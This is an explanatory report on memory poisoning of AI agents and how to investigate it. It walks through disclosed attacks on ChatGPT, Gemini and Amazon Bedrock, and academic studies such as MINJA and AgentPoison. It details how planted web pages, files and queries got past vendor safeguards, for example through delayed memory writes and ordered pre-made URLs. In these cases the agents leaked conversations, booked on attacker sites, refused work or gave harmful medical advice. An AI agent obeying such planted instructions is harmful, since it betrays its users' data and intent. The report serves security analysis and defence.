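# Memory poisoning of AI agents, and the difficulty of investigating it when a provider hosts the memory

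## How an AI agent's memory works and who keeps it

Memory poisoning is an attack in which someone causes an AI agent to store false facts or instructions that shape its later behaviour. An AI agent is software that uses a language model to carry out tasks such as reading email and web pages, editing files, running searches or placing orders. Many agents now keep notes between sessions so that users don't have to repeat themselves, and attackers target these notes. One planted note can influence the agent weeks later without any further message from the attacker, and by then the web page or email that carried it may no longer exist.

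When an agent's memory is poisoned, the enterprise (the organisation that uses the agent) has to find out what happened. The provider (the company that runs the model, the agent service or its memory) may hold some or all of the records the enterprise needs. The difficulty of the investigation depends on how the agent's memory works and whose machines store it.

### Write, store, retrieve

A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights, used to predict the text that follows a given passage. Ordinary use does not change the weights, so new information can affect the model's answer only if it is in the text the model receives at that moment, its context. When a chatbot appears to recall a remark from ten minutes ago, the software around the model has sent the earlier conversation again along with the new message. Once the session ends and the software stops sending the transcript,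 the remark has no further effect. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a Huawei Canada study of memory poisoning, calls models that process each interaction independently in this way "stateless".

The software around the model, called the harness, runs the agent's tools and assembles the context for each call to the model. It can also give the agent persistent memory by writing an item during one session, storing it, and retrieving it into the context of a later session. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), these steps are usually called formation, management and retrieval in academic surveys.

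Dash and colleagues put the arrangement into a short formula, $M = (S, W, R)$. $S$ is the persistent store. $W$ is the write function, which takes the current context and produces an update to the store. $R$ is the retrieval function, which takes a query and returns some subset of the stored entries, possibly none. (The notation simplifies a little. A real write often depends on what the store already holds, since a harness may overwrite an old entry instead of adding a second.)

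Suppose an employee tells a travel-booking agent that she likes aisle seats. Her message is part of the context $c$. The harness applies $W$ to $c$, which produces a new entry $e$ recording that she prefers the aisle. Three weeks later, in a new session, she asks for a flight to Lisbon, and this request is the query $q$. $R(q)$ returns $e$, perhaps along with an entry about her home airport, and the harness places what it returns in the context next to her request. The model answers using both $q$ and $R(q)$, and the agent books an aisle seat.

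By that point the preference is just a line of text in the context. Nothing in the line shows whether she typed it, the agent guessed it from an old itinerary, or it came from somebody else's email. The line lacks provenance, a record of where the entry came from, when, and through which identity and process. Dash and colleagues write that current systems have no robust mechanism for tracking provenance. Microsoft's *Secure agentic AI systems*, a page of design guidance, recommends that developers label every memory entry with its source, identity, timestamp and model version.

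Agents differ in how they carry out both functions. A write can come from a user's explicit request to remember something or from one of several automatic processes. Dash and colleagues count four write channels in all. Their paper also compares how two agents retrieve memory. OpenClaw fetches memory only when the model calls a search tool. Hermes, from the developer Nous Research, copies its persistent memory into the system prompt, the standing instructions at the head of the context, at the start of each session. Its $R$ therefore does not depend on $q$, and the line about aisle seats would be in its context even while it was fixing a spreadsheet.

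### What an entry contains, and in what form

Dash and colleagues divide long-term memory by content. Factual memory holds statements about the user or the environment, such as preferences and policies. Experience memory holds past actions and their results, so the agent can repeat what worked. Procedural memory holds reusable sequences of steps, which the agent loads when a new task matches. For the travel agent, the preference for an aisle seat is a fact; a note that the airline's own site rejected the company card last time is an experience; and a saved routine for filing the expense claim is a procedure. Dash and colleagues regard procedural memory as the higher-impact target because the agent executes what it finds there rather than just considering it.

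Researchers classify agent memory in several ways. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) divides it into factual, experiential and working memory, which holds the material in use during a single task. An older framework, CoALA, uses the categories working, episodic, semantic and procedural, taken from the psychologist Endel Tulving. Semantic memory corresponds roughly to factual memory, and episodic memory to experiential memory. Working memory matters less for poisoning because it does not outlast the task.

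These categories also overlap more than their labels suggest. A stored sentence about which website the company uses for bookings is worded as a fact, but it will influence the next booking as surely as an instruction would. Microsoft's guidance describes persistent memory as a "configuration layer" because an entry that the agent creates today can later affect which tools it selects and which requests it refuses.

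The form in which an agent's memory is stored affects how it can be examined later. Some agents keep memory as ordinary text files, which a person can open, copy and compare with an earlier backup. Others use a database, where an entry may carry an identifier and a date, but the reader depends on whatever interface the operator supplies. Memory can also take the form of session summaries. When the context fills up or the session closes, the harness has the model condense the history and saves the result, a process known as compaction. This can combine the user's words, a web page and the output of a tool in the same paragraph. Dash and colleagues observe that compaction prompts typically do not require the model to keep trusted and untrusted sources apart. Even an accurate summary can therefore be useless for determining who supplied what.

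### Indirect prompt injection

The employee supplied the aisle-seat preference herself, but much of what an agent reads comes from strangers, and attackers can use that content to manipulate the agent. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that the agent will read, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter who has a language model score CVs against a job's requirements. A candidate with no access to the recruiter's system puts hidden text in his CV that tells the model to approve him.

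David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, published the piece in December 2025 to warn security staff against treating prompt injection like SQL injection. In SQL injection, an attacker types a command into a field meant for data, and the database executes it. Engineers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix in advance which part is the command so that the database never interprets the rest as one. Language models have no equivalent separation. The recruiter's instruction and the candidate's CV reach the model as one sequence of tokens, the small units of text that models process, and the model predicts the next token from all of them. Developers can train a model to prioritise instructions, mark external text as data, or scan for suspicious content. David C argues that these measures impose a distinction that the technology itself does not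 make, and that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be.

That argument is based on how the models work. It is not evidence of how often attacks succeed, and the measures he lists do lower the odds. The practical advice that follows is to limit what an agent can do after reading untrusted text, assuming that some injections will get through. Persistent memory makes such limits harder to set, because saving a note looks like one of the most harmless things an agent can do.

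Dash and colleagues describe a second weakness. When a context contains text from several sources, the model cannot reliably tell which source a statement came from. So even a model that resisted every hidden command might save a stranger's claim as though the user had made it.

### What makes it memory poisoning

According to Dash and colleagues, an attacker has to make three things happen. The agent must write to memory during its normal work, and the attacker must control what the agent writes. The agent must then retrieve the entry in a later session, and the entry must influence its reasoning or actions without further involvement from the attacker.

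While comparing hotels, the travel agent from the earlier example reads a web page that falsely states that the employee's company books through a certain site, which the attacker runs. The agent saves this as company policy. A month later, the employee asks for a room in Madrid, and the agent retrieves the entry and enters her card details on the attacker's site. The attack worked without a command because the page's claim looked worth remembering. This is one reason a filter that scans for hidden instructions can miss this kind of attack.

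Each requirement can fail on its own. The harness may ask the user before it saves anything. A summary may garble the attacker's text until it is harmless. The entry may sit in the store for a year because nobody asks about hotels, or the model may retrieve it and not act on it. Dash and colleagues formally define an attack as a payload, a write channel and a target instruction, and count it as a success once the store contains the target instruction or a paraphrase of it. This definition is looser than their own list of objectives, and they measure the later effect separately. A reported success rate for memory poisoning may therefore refer to the write alone, and other papers define success differently.

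Their attacker is also weak. He can only leave content where the agent will come across it. He cannot read or edit the store, alter the system prompt, pose as the user or observe the model's reasoning, and he does not know which model the agent runs on. Some earlier researchers gave the attacker direct access to the memory, which makes the first two requirements trivial to meet and the results less informative about deployed systems.

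Memory poisoning differs from ordinary prompt injection mostly in how long its effect lasts. David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security firm Conscia, says in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) that the effect of an injection typically disappears when the conversation ends, whereas a planted fact may come back weeks later in a conversation the attacker has nothing to do with. An ordinary injection has to be in the context each time it is to work, but a poisoned memory has to be written only once, because the harness itself then supplies the attacker's text to the model. Attackers often use an indirect prompt injection to get the entry written. Microsoft's guidance points to the gap between exposure and execution. A defence that examines one exchange at a time can miss the connection between a web page read on one day and a routine booking made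 on another, and neither need look wrong.

Memory poisoning is different from training data poisoning, despite the similar name. In training data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the examples used to train a model, which damages the model's weights. This affects everyone who uses the model, and the developer may have to retrain it to remove the damage. Memory poisoning does not change the weights. It affects whichever users or agents share the memory store, and deleting the poisoned entry removes it, provided that someone can find the entry and the agent has not since created other entries based on it.

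### How OWASP and MITRE classify it

Two of the shared catalogues that security teams use to label incidents cover this attack. One is the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, released in December 2025 by OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of web security risks. OWASP (2025) describes the list as the work of more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners. Memory poisoning falls under the sixth entry, ASI06, "Memory & Context Poisoning". In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), the entry's co-lead, who works at Cisco, writes that the core issue is an agent that carries untrusted input forward instead of just processing it once. According to the post, that input can persist in memory, summaries, retrieved context, local configuration files and hooks, which are scripts that the harness runs automatically at set points.

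MITRE, an American research non-profit, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of the techniques that attackers use against AI systems. *ATLAS* (2026) lists memory poisoning under AML.T0080, AI Agent Context Poisoning, which dates from September 2025 and has two sub-techniques. "Memory" covers changes that persist across future chat sessions. "Thread" covers malicious instructions that last for the rest of one conversation thread. A thread can run over several sessions, so an injection can outlast a session without being stored in memory. In a shared Slack channel, one person's message can also affect what the agent does for the others. MITRE rates both sub-techniques "Demonstrated" and some related techniques, such as the poisoning of an agent's tools, "Realized". Poisoned datasets and models have a separate entry, AML.T0115.

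The two catalogues differ somewhat in how they classify memory poisoning. MITRE describes memory as a user-specific database that changes through normal conversation. This fits a chat assistant well but a coding agent's memory file on a developer's laptop less well, and ATLAS has another technique, AML.T0081, for tampering with an agent's configuration files. OWASP's category covers both. Two teams could reasonably give the same incident different ATLAS numbers, so incident counts by label may be unreliable.

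### Who keeps the memory

None of these definitions depends on where $S$ is, and an investigation depends on it heavily. Four arrangements are common enough to need names.

| Arrangement | Where the store sits | Who runs the write and retrieval software | What outsiders receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files on the enterprise's machine | Folders on a laptop or server | The enterprise, usually with a vendor's harness | The context of each model call, if the model runs elsewhere |
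| Service in the enterprise's own cloud account | Storage under the enterprise's account, on a cloud company's hardware | The cloud company, or the enterprise with software it deploys there | The context of each call, if the model runs outside the account |
| Provider-hosted memory | The provider's systems | The provider | Both the entries and the contexts |
| Self-hosted platform that calls an outside model | The enterprise's servers | The enterprise | The context of each call, with the retrieved entries in it |

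Local files give the enterprise the best view of the memory store but also the most ways to lose control of it. Any program with permission to write to the folder can change the agent's memory without going through $W$. The OWASP post describes a case Cisco found in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which a malicious payload reached persistent memory after a developer approved a routine software installation. The files also sit on individual machines, so a company with two thousand developers may have two thousand separate stores and no central copy of any of them.

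A memory service in the enterprise's own cloud account stores the entries in one place, where the enterprise can copy them and control who has access. The cloud company still decides which operations its service can log, and the enterprise usually has to turn on the more detailed logging before an incident for it to be useful.

Provider-hosted memory takes the least effort to adopt. Here $S$, $W$ and $R$ all run on the provider's systems, and the enterprise reaches them through a settings page, an administrator's console or a programming interface. If these tools show only the current entries, the enterprise can see that a false policy is in the store but not what it replaced or which session produced it. The provider may hold a trace (a step-by-step record of the agent's run) that would show both. Whether the enterprise can obtain that trace depends on the product's design and the contract.

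An enterprise that builds its own platform keeps the store and the harness, and can record whatever it likes about both. Developers can build on existing tools. RAND's *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results* mentions mem0 and Zep, which add memory to language models, and LangGraph, which developers can use to build hierarchical memory for agents. However, the enterprise does not control the model. Each call sends the provider a context that includes $R(q)$, so the provider receives the memory a few entries at a time without hosting it, and keeps those entries for its retention period.

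In all four arrangements, someone has to decide how long to keep old entries and logs, and the standard advice differs. RAND's guide advises organisations to disable, encrypt or purge stored memory they no longer need, so that nobody can reuse or expose it. Microsoft advises them to keep enough history to investigate an incident and roll the memory back, but acknowledges that they must weigh this against privacy and cost. An enterprise that runs its own store can decide this for itself, while a customer of provider-hosted memory has to choose among the settings the provider offers. If poisoning is discovered after the provider's retention period has ended, the entry may still be active even though the record of its origin has been deleted.

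## Planting instructions through a web page: ChatGPT, Gemini and Amazon Bedrock

In 2024 Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who runs the blog Embrace The Red, poisoned the memory of OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. The false entries were stored on OpenAI's and Google's systems. Rehberger could see them much as any user could, through a settings page and a short notice in the chat.

### ChatGPT in 2024

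OpenAI introduced memory in February 2024 and extended it to Free, Plus, Team and Enterprise users that September, according to The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024). The model saved an entry by calling a memory tool, and the harness copied saved entries into the system prompt of later chats. In Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT: Hacking Memories with Prompt Injection*, Rehberger tested whether a stranger's text could trigger that tool. He tried a document in a connected Google Drive, an uploaded image, and a web page that ChatGPT opened with its browsing tool.

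The document and the image worked. Rehberger planted dozens of false entries in one go, and found that an injection could also delete everything in the store. The web page was harder, because ChatGPT read it but at first didn't call the memory tool. Rehberger suspected that OpenAI had blocked tools in any chat that contained untrusted text. After further tests, he concluded that there was no such block, and that the model only tended not to call the tool, which clever wording could overcome. He succeeded by having the model carry out another tool request first, which worked "at least 2-3 times", or by postponing the write to a later turn, which he called flaky. He doesn't say how often he failed, so his counts show that a web page could write to memory but not how reliably.

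OpenAI closed his report as a "Model Safety Issue" and did not treat it as a security vulnerability. Rehberger disagreed, because a false entry affects the integrity of the user's stored data and of every later conversation. He later demonstrated more damaging uses. In Embrace The Red's *Sorry, ChatGPT Is Under Maintenance*, a planted entry made ChatGPT refuse to work across sessions until the user found and deleted it.

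The best known of these demonstrations is SpAIware, which combined a planted memory with an older way of stealing data. When a chat application displays an image from the web, it requests the image's address from the server that hosts it. An injection can make the model add the user's words to that address, and the server's owner can then read them in the logs. Rehberger had reported this leak to OpenAI in April 2023. In December 2023 OpenAI began checking image addresses before ChatGPT displayed the images, but the check ran in the user's application and only the web version had it. The iOS application was still vulnerable, and so were the macOS and Android applications that OpenAI released in 2024.

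Without memory, an attacker could use the leak for only one chat. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes how Rehberger used memory to extend it to later chats. A user of the macOS application asks ChatGPT to look at an untrusted page. Instructions on the page make the model save an entry that directs it to send out the conversation with every reply. After that single visit, the harness places the entry in the context of each new chat, and the attacker's server receives what the user types and what ChatGPT answers through an image too small or faint to notice. Rehberger added that an attacker could technically use the same connection to send the assistant new instructions.

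Rehberger reported the full attack in June 2024. OpenAI released a fix that September, in version 1.2024.247 of the application, and he presented the attack at a security conference on 20 September. The fix closed the image route, but Rehberger pointed out that a web page or document could still write to memory. He advised users to review their stored memories regularly.

Such a review can find a strange entry but may not explain it. When Rehberger inspected ChatGPT's memory in 2024, each entry had a date, but it was not the date ChatGPT had added the entry, and he could not work out what it meant. An investigator who assumed it showed when the entry was added would have searched the wrong day's chats.

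### What OpenAI restricted afterwards

Other researchers soon found new ways to write to ChatGPT's memory. By December 2024, ChatGPT was passing its web browsing to a separate model, SearchGPT, which had no access to the user's memories. The security company Tenable, in *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*, got SearchGPT to include instructions from a web page in its output, and ChatGPT, which could write memories, acted on them. The attacker didn't need a website, because the instructions could go in a comment under a news article or blog post. Tenable listed the flaw as unpatched. The last entry in its timeline, from March 2025, is its sixth request for a status update, so the advisory doesn't show whether or when OpenAI later fixed the flaw.

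By the autumn of 2025, OpenAI had added two memory restrictions to ChatGPT, according to the security company Radware. A chat that used Connectors, which link ChatGPT to services such as Gmail, could not use memory afterwards. ChatGPT also refused to open web addresses that an attacker had stored in memory. In Radware's *ZombieAgent*, Zvika Babo found that the first restriction did not stop ChatGPT from reading its memory first and then using a Connector. A file that the user shared could also still cause ChatGPT to write to memory.

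Babo used such a file to plant an entry that made ChatGPT look up a particular email from the attacker whenever the user sent a message, and carry out the instructions in it. The entry needed no web address, so the second restriction did not block it. Someone who examined only the memory store would find a rule about reading an email. The instructions for stealing data would be in the user's mailbox, which a different company might host.

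To get the data out, Babo had to work around a restriction OpenAI had added, which stopped ChatGPT from adding information to web addresses. He supplied a set of ready-made addresses and had ChatGPT open them in an order that spelled out the stolen text. Radware reported the attack in September 2025, and the bug-reporting service BugCrowd reproduced it within days. OpenAI fixed it on 16 December, and Radware published its account on 8 January 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*. Radware claims a 100% success rate for an improved version of the attack but doesn't say how many attempts it made, and it sells protection against attacks of this type.

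Later that month, OpenAI described a stricter rule for links in *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026). An agent may automatically load an address only if an independent crawler, which has no access to users' conversations, has already seen that exact address on the public web. For any other address, the agent must look elsewhere or the user gets a warning. A new set of addresses like Babo's should fail this test unless the crawler has already found them. OpenAI writes that the rule protects against leaks through the address itself and does not guarantee that a page's content is trustworthy.

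OpenAI also offers an optional setting for people and organisations with sensitive data. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the setting limits browsing to cached pages and turns off agent mode and deep research, ChatGPT's tool for longer web investigations. The setting "does not change memory", and an injection in a cached page or an uploaded file can still affect an answer.

Most of these measures make it harder to send stolen data out, which is sensible because a leak is often the worst outcome. But a planted entry can also do harm without sending anything to the attacker, and a check on outgoing addresses would not catch that. For example, Radware altered the medical history in a user's stored memories, and ChatGPT then gave harmful medical advice.

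### Gemini and the delayed write

Google generally prevented Gemini from calling sensitive tools while it processed untrusted content, and this restriction appeared to cover the memory tool. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* describes how Rehberger got around it by delaying the memory write by one turn.

Rehberger uploaded a document that was mostly ordinary text about Albert Einstein and asked Gemini for a summary. Hidden instructions in the document made Gemini add a condition to its summary that it should save certain facts about him if he next gave an ordinary reply. The summary ended with a friendly question that invited such a reply. When Rehberger answered it, Gemini called the memory tool and saved several false details, including that he was 102 years old. He then asked Gemini his age to check that the entry worked.

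The restriction failed because it applied while Gemini was reading the document, when a request to save something was plainly suspect. One turn later, the newest message came from the user and the condition was part of Gemini's own earlier answer. Gemini treated the write as the user's request, although he had only agreed to hear more about Einstein. A record that named the user as the source of the write would be wrong about who chose the content, even though the user did send the last message.

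Rehberger reported the attack in December 2024, more than a year after he had reported the underlying technique. He says Google rated both its likelihood and its impact as low. That rating has some support, because the victim has to open the attacker's document and then continue the conversation, and Gemini displays an alert, with a link to the saved information, whenever it writes to memory. Christian Schneider, a security consultant, disputes the rating in *Memory poisoning in AI agents* (2026). He argues that the replies the attack depends on occur in nearly every conversation and that users rarely notice the alert. The first point is hard to deny, but he offers no data for the second, and how much the alert protects users depends on how often they notice it.

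Rehberger recommended that Gemini ask the user before saving any new memory, and before using any sensitive tool once a chat contains untrusted text. He promised to update his post if Google changed anything, and the post records no fix. In June 2025 Google (2025) described several defences it had added to Gemini, including classifiers that look for injections and a framework for asking the user to confirm actions.

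Two months later, *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) reported further attacks on assistants built on Gemini, which the researchers had disclosed to Google in advance. They used emails, calendar invitations and shared documents to carry out 14 attack scenarios, and permanent memory poisoning was one of their five classes of threat. Google replied that it had deployed mitigations to all users before the study came out. In another post, on the security of its Workspace office software, Google writes that indirect prompt injection is not the kind of problem "you “solve” and move on".

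### A travel assistant on Amazon Bedrock

Users of ChatGPT and Gemini get whatever protections OpenAI and Google have built in, but an enterprise that builds its own assistant has to choose many of the protections itself. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested an assistant with few of these protections switched on. Royce Lu and Jay Chen described the test in *When AI Remembers Too Much*, published on 9 October 2025.

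Lu and Chen's travel assistant ran on Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents within a customer's Amazon Web Services (AWS) account. The assistant could book, look up and cancel trips, and read outside websites. It used Nova Premier, one of Amazon's own models, with Amazon's default prompt templates. Each user had a separate memory, so a poisoned entry could affect only the person whose session produced it. Lu and Chen did not turn on Guardrails, Amazon's optional filters for model inputs and outputs.

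When a developer turns on memory in Bedrock Agents, the service writes an entry at the end of every session, whether the user closes the session or it times out. It sends the conversation to a language model with instructions to summarize it, and saves the summary under an identifier that usually belongs to one user. The developer can keep summaries for up to 365 days. The service adds them to every new session, whatever the user asks about.

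The attack took seven steps:

1. The attacker builds a web page listing five American national parks for a summer holiday, with their nearest airports, and hides instructions in it that a human visitor cannot see.
2. The attacker sends the link to the victim.
3. The victim gives the link to the assistant and asks it to read the guide.
4. The assistant fetches the page with its web-reading tool and answers the question about the parks.
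5. After the session ends, the summarising model follows the hidden instructions and copies the attacker's text into its summary under an invented topic. Bedrock saves the summary to memory.
6. Several days later, the victim returns to book a flight from Washington to Kalispell, Montana, for a visit to Glacier National Park. Bedrock puts the saved summary into the assistant's context.
7. The assistant books the flight. It also requests an address on the attacker's server, with the victim's data written into the address.

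Lu and Chen describe the last step as the theft of the user's conversation history. Their example shows only the theft of the new booking's details, though either would be useful to an attacker.

### Why the summariser was the weak point

Bedrock gives the model one prompt for the live conversation and another for the summary. The web page's text ends up in both, because the transcript sent to the summariser includes tool results as well as the user's and assistant's messages. The page was the only part of the summariser's input that the attacker could control, but it was enough for the attack to work. Lu and Chen wrote their hidden text for the summariser and arranged it so that the model would read the central part as its own instructions rather than as material to summarise.

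Amazon's default summary template probably helped the attack. It requires the summary to cover at least the user's goals and the assistant's actions, which leaves room for other topics, and it tells the model never to forget any detail of the conversation. These instructions are reasonable for an assistant with memory, but they give the model little basis for leaving out a stranger's text. Bedrock then saved every topic in the summary automatically, so no person or program checked whether the invented one belonged there.

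The live conversation looked normal because the attack targeted the summary written afterwards. The hidden instructions had nothing to do with national parks, and the model left them out of its answer. Anyone who later reread the chat would find a question about holidays and a useful reply. The attacker's text was in the raw result of the tool call, which users don't normally see, and then in the summary. ChatGPT and Gemini had at least displayed a notice when Rehberger's entries went into memory, whereas Bedrock wrote to memory after the user had left.

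The same text also had more authority in the second session. In the first, the model received it as website content. In the second, Bedrock placed it in the system instructions, which models tend to follow more closely than any other input. In its default template for the conversation, Amazon also directs the model to keep to its instructions when a user asks for something that would violate them. The model's written plan for the booking included the attacker's step alongside the genuine ones.

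The summary template also gives the summariser the summaries from earlier sessions as background. The summariser might therefore copy a planted instruction into a new summary, so deleting the original entry might not be enough to remove the instruction. Lu and Chen do not report testing this.

### Amazon's reply

Unit 42 reviewed the findings with Amazon before publishing them. Amazon welcomed the research but said the problem was easy to mitigate, because Guardrails protects against it effectively when the prompt-attack policy is switched on. Unit 42 agrees that Guardrails, together with Bedrock's default pre-processing prompt, can stop this specific attack. The pre-processing prompt has a model check whether the user's input is safe to process.

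Unit 42 also writes that the attack does not reveal a vulnerability in Bedrock. It blames a flaw in language models, which cannot reliably tell harmless input from malicious input, and says no complete solution exists. Both positions can be right, because a filter may catch this page and others like it while the model behind it remains just as easy to mislead. They differ on how much an enterprise should rely on the filter, and the article has no evidence to settle that, since Lu and Chen do not report repeating the attack with Guardrails on. The pre-processing prompt seems less likely to help, at least as the article describes it, because the victim's input was a request to read a travel guide and the malicious text arrived later, from the website.

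Lu and Chen also do not say how many times they tried the attack, how often the summariser copied the instructions, or how often the assistant then followed them. They tested one model and assumed the victim would pass on the link. Their result shows that the whole attack can work on a commercial service with default prompts. Benchmarks such as MPBench are a better guide to how often attacks succeed and how many a filter detects. Palo Alto Networks also has a commercial interest in the findings, because the article recommends the company's filtering product alongside Amazon's.

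Unit 42 advises customers to use Bedrock's model invocation logs and traces, which can support a later investigation.

### One agent writing to another's memory

In the travel demonstration, separate memories limited the damage to one user. In April 2026 Unit 42 reported that default permissions had removed the separation between whole agents on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a platform for running agents. The case involved the platform's starter toolkit, a command-line program that sets up a new agent. The toolkit creates a memory store for the agent, a repository for its packaged software, and a role, which is the set of permissions the agent has in the AWS account.

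The default role gave an agent access to every AgentCore memory in the account, not only its own. An attacker who had taken over one agent could therefore read or alter another agent's memory if they knew its identifier. The role also let an agent download the packaged software of any other agent, and Unit 42 found the memory identifier in a file inside one such package. The researchers called this combination of permissions "Agent God Mode".

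The article has weaker evidence for the last step, poisoning the second agent's memory. It shows the downloaded package and the recovered identifier, but says only that the permissions would allow the poisoning. It does not show a poisoned agent misbehaving in a later session. Still, the permissions are explicit, and an attacker with write access does not need to trick a summariser.

Such an attack would be confusing to investigate. Suppose a company runs a public-facing travel agent and an internal finance agent in the same account. An attacker takes over the travel agent and uses it to add a false payment rule to the finance agent's memory. The finance agent may never have read a malicious page, so searching its conversations and documents would find nothing. The investigator would need a record of which role wrote the rule, and would then have to examine the travel agent.

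Unit 42 reported the problem to AWS on 17 November 2025, and AWS replied with clarifications on 28 January 2026. AWS said that the roles the toolkit creates automatically do not follow the principle of least privilege, under which each program gets only the permissions it needs, and "should never be used in a production system". It added a warning to its documentation that the roles are for development and testing. Unit 42 mentions no change to the default permissions. Customers who have already deployed agents with those roles have to write narrower ones themselves.

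## Attacks through ordinary queries, documents and email: MINJA and later experiments

The demonstrations by Rehberger, Radware and Unit 42 show that memory poisoning can work on commercial products, but they give little idea of how often it does. Academic researchers have tried to measure this since 2024, mostly on agents they run themselves. Their success rates range from zero to almost 100%, and much of the difference comes from what each study lets the attacker control. Poisoning is easy for an attacker who can edit the memory store, but one who can only send an email has to get text through every stage of the agent's memory without seeing any of them.

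### Writing to the store directly: AgentPoison

In *AgentPoison* (2024), the attacker puts records directly into an agent's long-term memory or a knowledge base it searches. The attack also needs a trigger, which is text that makes the agent retrieve those records when it appears in a later request. The researchers used an optimisation procedure to find reliable triggers. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), the agents retrieved the planted records in 81.2% of tests and completed the attack in 62.6%, although the attacker had poisoned fewer than 0.1% of the entries.

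Few outsiders can write to an agent's memory store, and the attacker must also get the trigger into somebody's request. *MEMSAD* (2026) repeated the attack on a store of 1,000 entries. Requests that contained the trigger always retrieved the planted records, but GPT-4o-mini acted on them only 20% of the time when it answered in plain text and 48% when it could use tools. Earlier modelling had put the rate at 68%.

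### Sharing an agent with the victim: MINJA

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack that removed the need for direct access to the memory. The attacker needs only an ordinary account on an agent whose users all share one memory. The researchers consider shared memory common, because an agent performs better with a large pool of past cases. Giving each user a separate memory, as in Unit 42's travel assistant, would block the attack unless the attacker took over the victim's account.

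MINJA targets experience memory, where the agent stores each completed task as a query paired with the reasoning steps it produced. When a new query arrives, the harness finds the few most similar stored queries and places those pairs in the context before the new query. The model treats the pairs as worked examples and tends to reason in the same way, so a bad example in memory can mislead the agent when somebody else asks a similar question.

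Suppose an attacker wants a hospital's agent to answer every question about patient A with patient B's data. The ideal record would pair an ordinary question about A with reasoning that looks up B. However, the attacker can write only the question, and the agent has no reason to look up B by itself. MINJA gets it to do so gradually:

1. The attacker asks an ordinary question about A and adds a few sentences claiming that A's data has moved to B's record. The agent accepts this, notes the move as the first step of its reasoning, and looks up B. It then stores the whole exchange.
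2. The attacker asks again with a shorter version of the claim. The agent retrieves the earlier exchange as an example and reasons the same way.
3. The attacker keeps shortening the claim until only the ordinary question is left. The agent, following its own earlier examples, still looks up B.
4. Later, a doctor asks about A. The harness retrieves the attacker's records because their questions resemble hers, and the agent gives her B's data.

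An investigator who opened the attacker's last record would find a routine question followed by the agent's own reasoning. The false claim would appear only as a step in that reasoning, and the investigator would need the earlier records to trace it to a user.

Dong and colleagues tested three agents. EHRAgent answers questions about hospital databases by writing code. RAP shops in a simulated online store. The third, which the researchers built themselves, answers multiple-choice questions. In each setting they tried nine pairs of a victim term and a replacement, such as two patient numbers, with 10 or 15 attack queries per pair. They mixed the attack queries with harmless queries from other users.

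| Agent and attack | Model | Injection success | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, swapped patients | GPT-4 | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| EHRAgent, swapped medications | GPT-4 | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| RAP, swapped products | GPT-4 | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| RAP, swapped products | GPT-4o | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Question answering, wrong answers | GPT-4 | 100% | 68.9% |
| Question answering, wrong answers | GPT-4o | 100% | 68.9% |

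Injection success, the share of attack queries for which the agent produced the intended false reasoning, averaged 98.2% and exceeded 95% in all six settings. Attack success, the share of later queries about the victim term for which the false reasoning reappeared, averaged 76.8% and exceeded 70% in only three settings. Dash and colleagues use "attack success rate" differently in their benchmark, MPBench, where it measures only the write to memory.

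The attack was also hard to filter. Dong and colleagues had GPT-4o check incoming queries with a prompt written for the hospital attack. It caught 131 of 135 malicious queries about swapped patients and none of the 135 in the shopping test. With a more general prompt, it caught 53 of the shopping queries but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless queries to the hospital agent.

### The effect of genuine memories

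Sunil, Sinha and colleagues argue in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (January 2026) that the MINJA tests were idealised, because a hospital agent in regular use would already hold many genuine records. They tested a health-record agent with one pair of patients and 50 wordings of the attack. With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 52.94% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. After they gave the agent six genuine memories, two of them about the victim, the success rates fell to 6.67% and 0%, respectively.

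The two models seem to have resisted the attack for different reasons. The harness retrieved only three memories per query, and with GPT-4o-mini these were often genuine. Llama almost always accepted the malicious instruction but followed the correct examples when it answered. When Sunil and colleagues raised the number of retrieved memories to ten and the number of attack queries from two to four, the success rate recovered to 38% and 27.27%. Doubling the attack queries alone had made little difference.

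Their criticism is fair in one important respect, because none of the harmless queries that Dong and colleagues mixed in (50 in the hospital and shopping tests) mentioned the victim. A real patient would probably have a history that competed with the attacker's records. Dong and colleagues' own results also support the criticism, at least for swapped patients. In a smaller test with three pairs, attack success for those swaps fell from 68.9% with 25 harmless queries to 31.1% with 100, but it stayed above 80% for medications and products.

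However, Sunil and colleagues tested a much weaker attacker, who sent two to four attack queries, compared with 15 for Dong and colleagues' attacker. They also retrieved memories by counting the character changes needed to turn one query into another, while Dong and colleagues compared embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Several of the percentages, including 6.67% and 52.94%, cannot come from 50 runs, and the tables give no counts. The direction of the effect is therefore more reliable than its size. *MEMSAD* reports an effect in the same direction, with a store of 1,000 entries diluting MINJA by a factor of 4.6.

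Sunil and colleagues also had a model score each candidate memory for trustworthiness before the agent stored it. GPT-4o-mini rejected all 23 candidates, including harmless ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave a perfect score to 82 of 151 candidates, and 54 of those 82 were malicious. A high trust score in a memory log may therefore show only that a model rated the entry as trustworthy.

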